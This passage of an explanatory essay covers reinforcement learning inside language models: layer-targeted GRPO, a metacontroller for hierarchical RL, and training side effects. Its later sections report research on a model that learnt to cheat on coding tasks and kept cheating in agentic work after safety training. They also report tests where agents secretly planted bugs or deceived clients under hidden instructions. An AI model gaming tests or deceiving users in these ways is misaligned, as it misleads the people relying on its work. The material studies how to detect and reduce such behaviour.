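The gains are modest and depend on choosing the right settings. With 50 initial steps instead of 30, Qwen3-4B scored 42.1 per cent, and with 70 it scored 9.9 per cent, far below the untrained model. For Qwen3-8B, starting with layer 21 gave 53.6 per cent, much worse than GRPO alone. The researchers propose choosing the last layer at which the feed-forward block still makes the token probabilities more uncertain. In all four models, this rule picked the best of the three layers they tried.

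Calling these intermediate probabilities a policy is a stretch, because no program selects a token from them. The actions are still tokens, and GRPO alone also changes layer 6, since its gradient passes through every layer. The method differs from GRPO alone in where the reward signal enters the network. A developer who knew only the model's final probabilities would have had no basis for choosing that point.

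### Choosing destinations inside the network

All these methods explore one token at a time, which fails when success requires a long run of correct choices and the only reward comes at the end. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) tried making the choices inside the network instead. Their networks predict movements rather than words, for an agent on a grid or a simulated four-legged robot that has to visit coloured places in a particular order.

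The researchers first trained networks to predict the next action in recordings of expert agents. The recordings were not labeled with the agents' destinations, but on the grid, linear probes could read the current destination from the residual stream. They then trained a matrix U for each destination, which changes the stream from h to h + Uh at one layer. By switching on these matrices in the right order, they got the networks to complete longer courses, with destinations in orders that had never appeared in training. This worked best near the middle of the network, although the probes could read the destination all the way to the last layer.

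Those matrices still required someone to label the destinations. To avoid this, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a second network, the metacontroller, to generate the matrices from a short code z. At each time step t, it blends a newly proposed code z̃ with the old one:

z(t) = β × z̃(t) + (1 − β) × z(t − 1)

When β is near 0, the agent keeps its current destination, and when β is near 1, it switches. The metacontroller learnt this from recordings, with access to what came later in each one. Its β ended up close to 0 or 1, and it switched where the expert's destination changed.

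In the final test, a new policy chose the codes without seeing the future and received a single reward for completing an entire course. It learnt to complete courses with a high success rate in both environments. GRPO on individual movements learnt nothing useful in a million attempts, because the pre-trained network completed a course by chance only about once in a million attempts. A metacontroller that had to pick a new code at every time step also failed, as did one trained jointly with the prediction network instead of afterwards.

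The larger actions help by reducing the number of possibilities to search. In an example with invented numbers, choosing among eight destinations at each of four stages allows 8⁴, or 4,096, plans, whereas choosing among four directions at each of forty steps allows about 10²⁴ routes.

This is strong evidence that single steps can be the wrong actions to explore with. Kobayashi and colleagues still use a decision process, with activations as the observations, codes as the actions and the original network as part of the environment, so their result doesn't count against decision processes in general. They built their tasks out of destinations, so an action that means "go to blue" fits perfectly. Reasoning in words may not divide up so neatly. They propose applying the method to such reasoning as future work and advise caution about results from such a controlled setting.

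### Training on one text and behaviour on another

Developers also need to know what else will change when they train a model on a particular kind of text. A complete table of π would not tell them. Suppose a small training step raises the log probability of token a in state s. The log probability of token b in another state s′ then changes by approximately

η × ∇log π(a|s) · ∇log π(b|s′)

where η is the step size and the dot multiplies the two lists of derivatives entry by entry and adds up the results. The change is large if the two predictions depend on the same parameters. In a lookup table like Block's, every state has its own entries, so the product is zero and training on one conversation leaves all the others as they were. A network with exactly the same probabilities would usually change elsewhere too.

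The two networks that complete "He works as" would also respond differently to the same training. Suppose developers train both to avoid "accountant" after "an". The frequency network can learn this and still write "an" 70 per cent of the time. If the noun-first network learns it by lowering the weight of "accountant", it will write "an" less often, even though the training didn't target the article.

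In real models, the side effects can be much broader. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues examined a model from earlier work by MacDiarmid and others. The model had been trained on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, and had then learnt to cheat through reinforcement learning. After that, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had trained it to. Safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in coding tasks where it acted on its own.

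Researchers applied the Jacobian lens to this model at several stages of training, using 40 ordinary coding requests. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the lens's readings at the start of the model's responses after it was trained on the documents, before it had received any rewards for cheating. Safety training made these words less frequent but didn't remove them. The readings don't establish that the representations cause the cheating, but a developer could take them as a warning that good behaviour in conversation doesn't rule out cheating elsewhere.

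Gurnee and colleagues also used their account of the model's internal reasoning to predict an effect of training. They had argued that a model reasons silently with representations of things it could say. If so, teaching it what to say when someone interrupts it should change how it behaves when nobody does. They tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5 with a method called counterfactual reflection training:

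1. They took 10,000 tasks, let the model work on each and cut it off at a random point.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They had the model write a reflection with the help of 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how its models should behave.
4. They deleted the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone.

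The training adjusted the model only on the words of the reflections. In later tests, nobody asked it to reflect, and it didn't write any reflections.

One test used 27 transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and secretly planted one. The model had to continue as that agent and summarise its progress. The other test used 100 scenarios in which the model had a professional role and a hidden instruction to deceive, such as by exaggerating legal risks to bring in fees. A language model graded the responses from 0 for full disclosure to 1 for outright deception.

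After training, the lens showed words such as "ethical" and "honestly" before the model began to answer. To test whether these representations mattered, the researchers removed the directions for such words from both the original and the trained model, 176 words in the first test and 63 in the second.

| Average deception score | Original model | Trained model | Original, directions removed | Trained, directions removed |
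|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the directions cancelled most of the improvement. Removing them from the original model had no effect, so the intervention doesn't make every model less honest. The improvement therefore seems to depend on the concepts that training added.

The result of the second test is less clear. Removing the directions also made the original model more deceptive, so part of the trained model's rise from 0.05 to 0.23 may not come from undoing the training. The trained model still scored 0.25 lower than the original when the directions were removed from both, compared with 0.33 lower before, so most of the benefit survived. Gurnee and colleagues think the remaining benefit may depend on concepts missing from their word list, or on changes that the lens can't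 detect.

Someone might also have guessed, without looking inside the model, that practice in talking about honesty would make it more honest. That guess would have been right about both tests, but it gives no reason to expect that removing the directions for a list of words would undo most of the change on the first test and leave most of it on the second.
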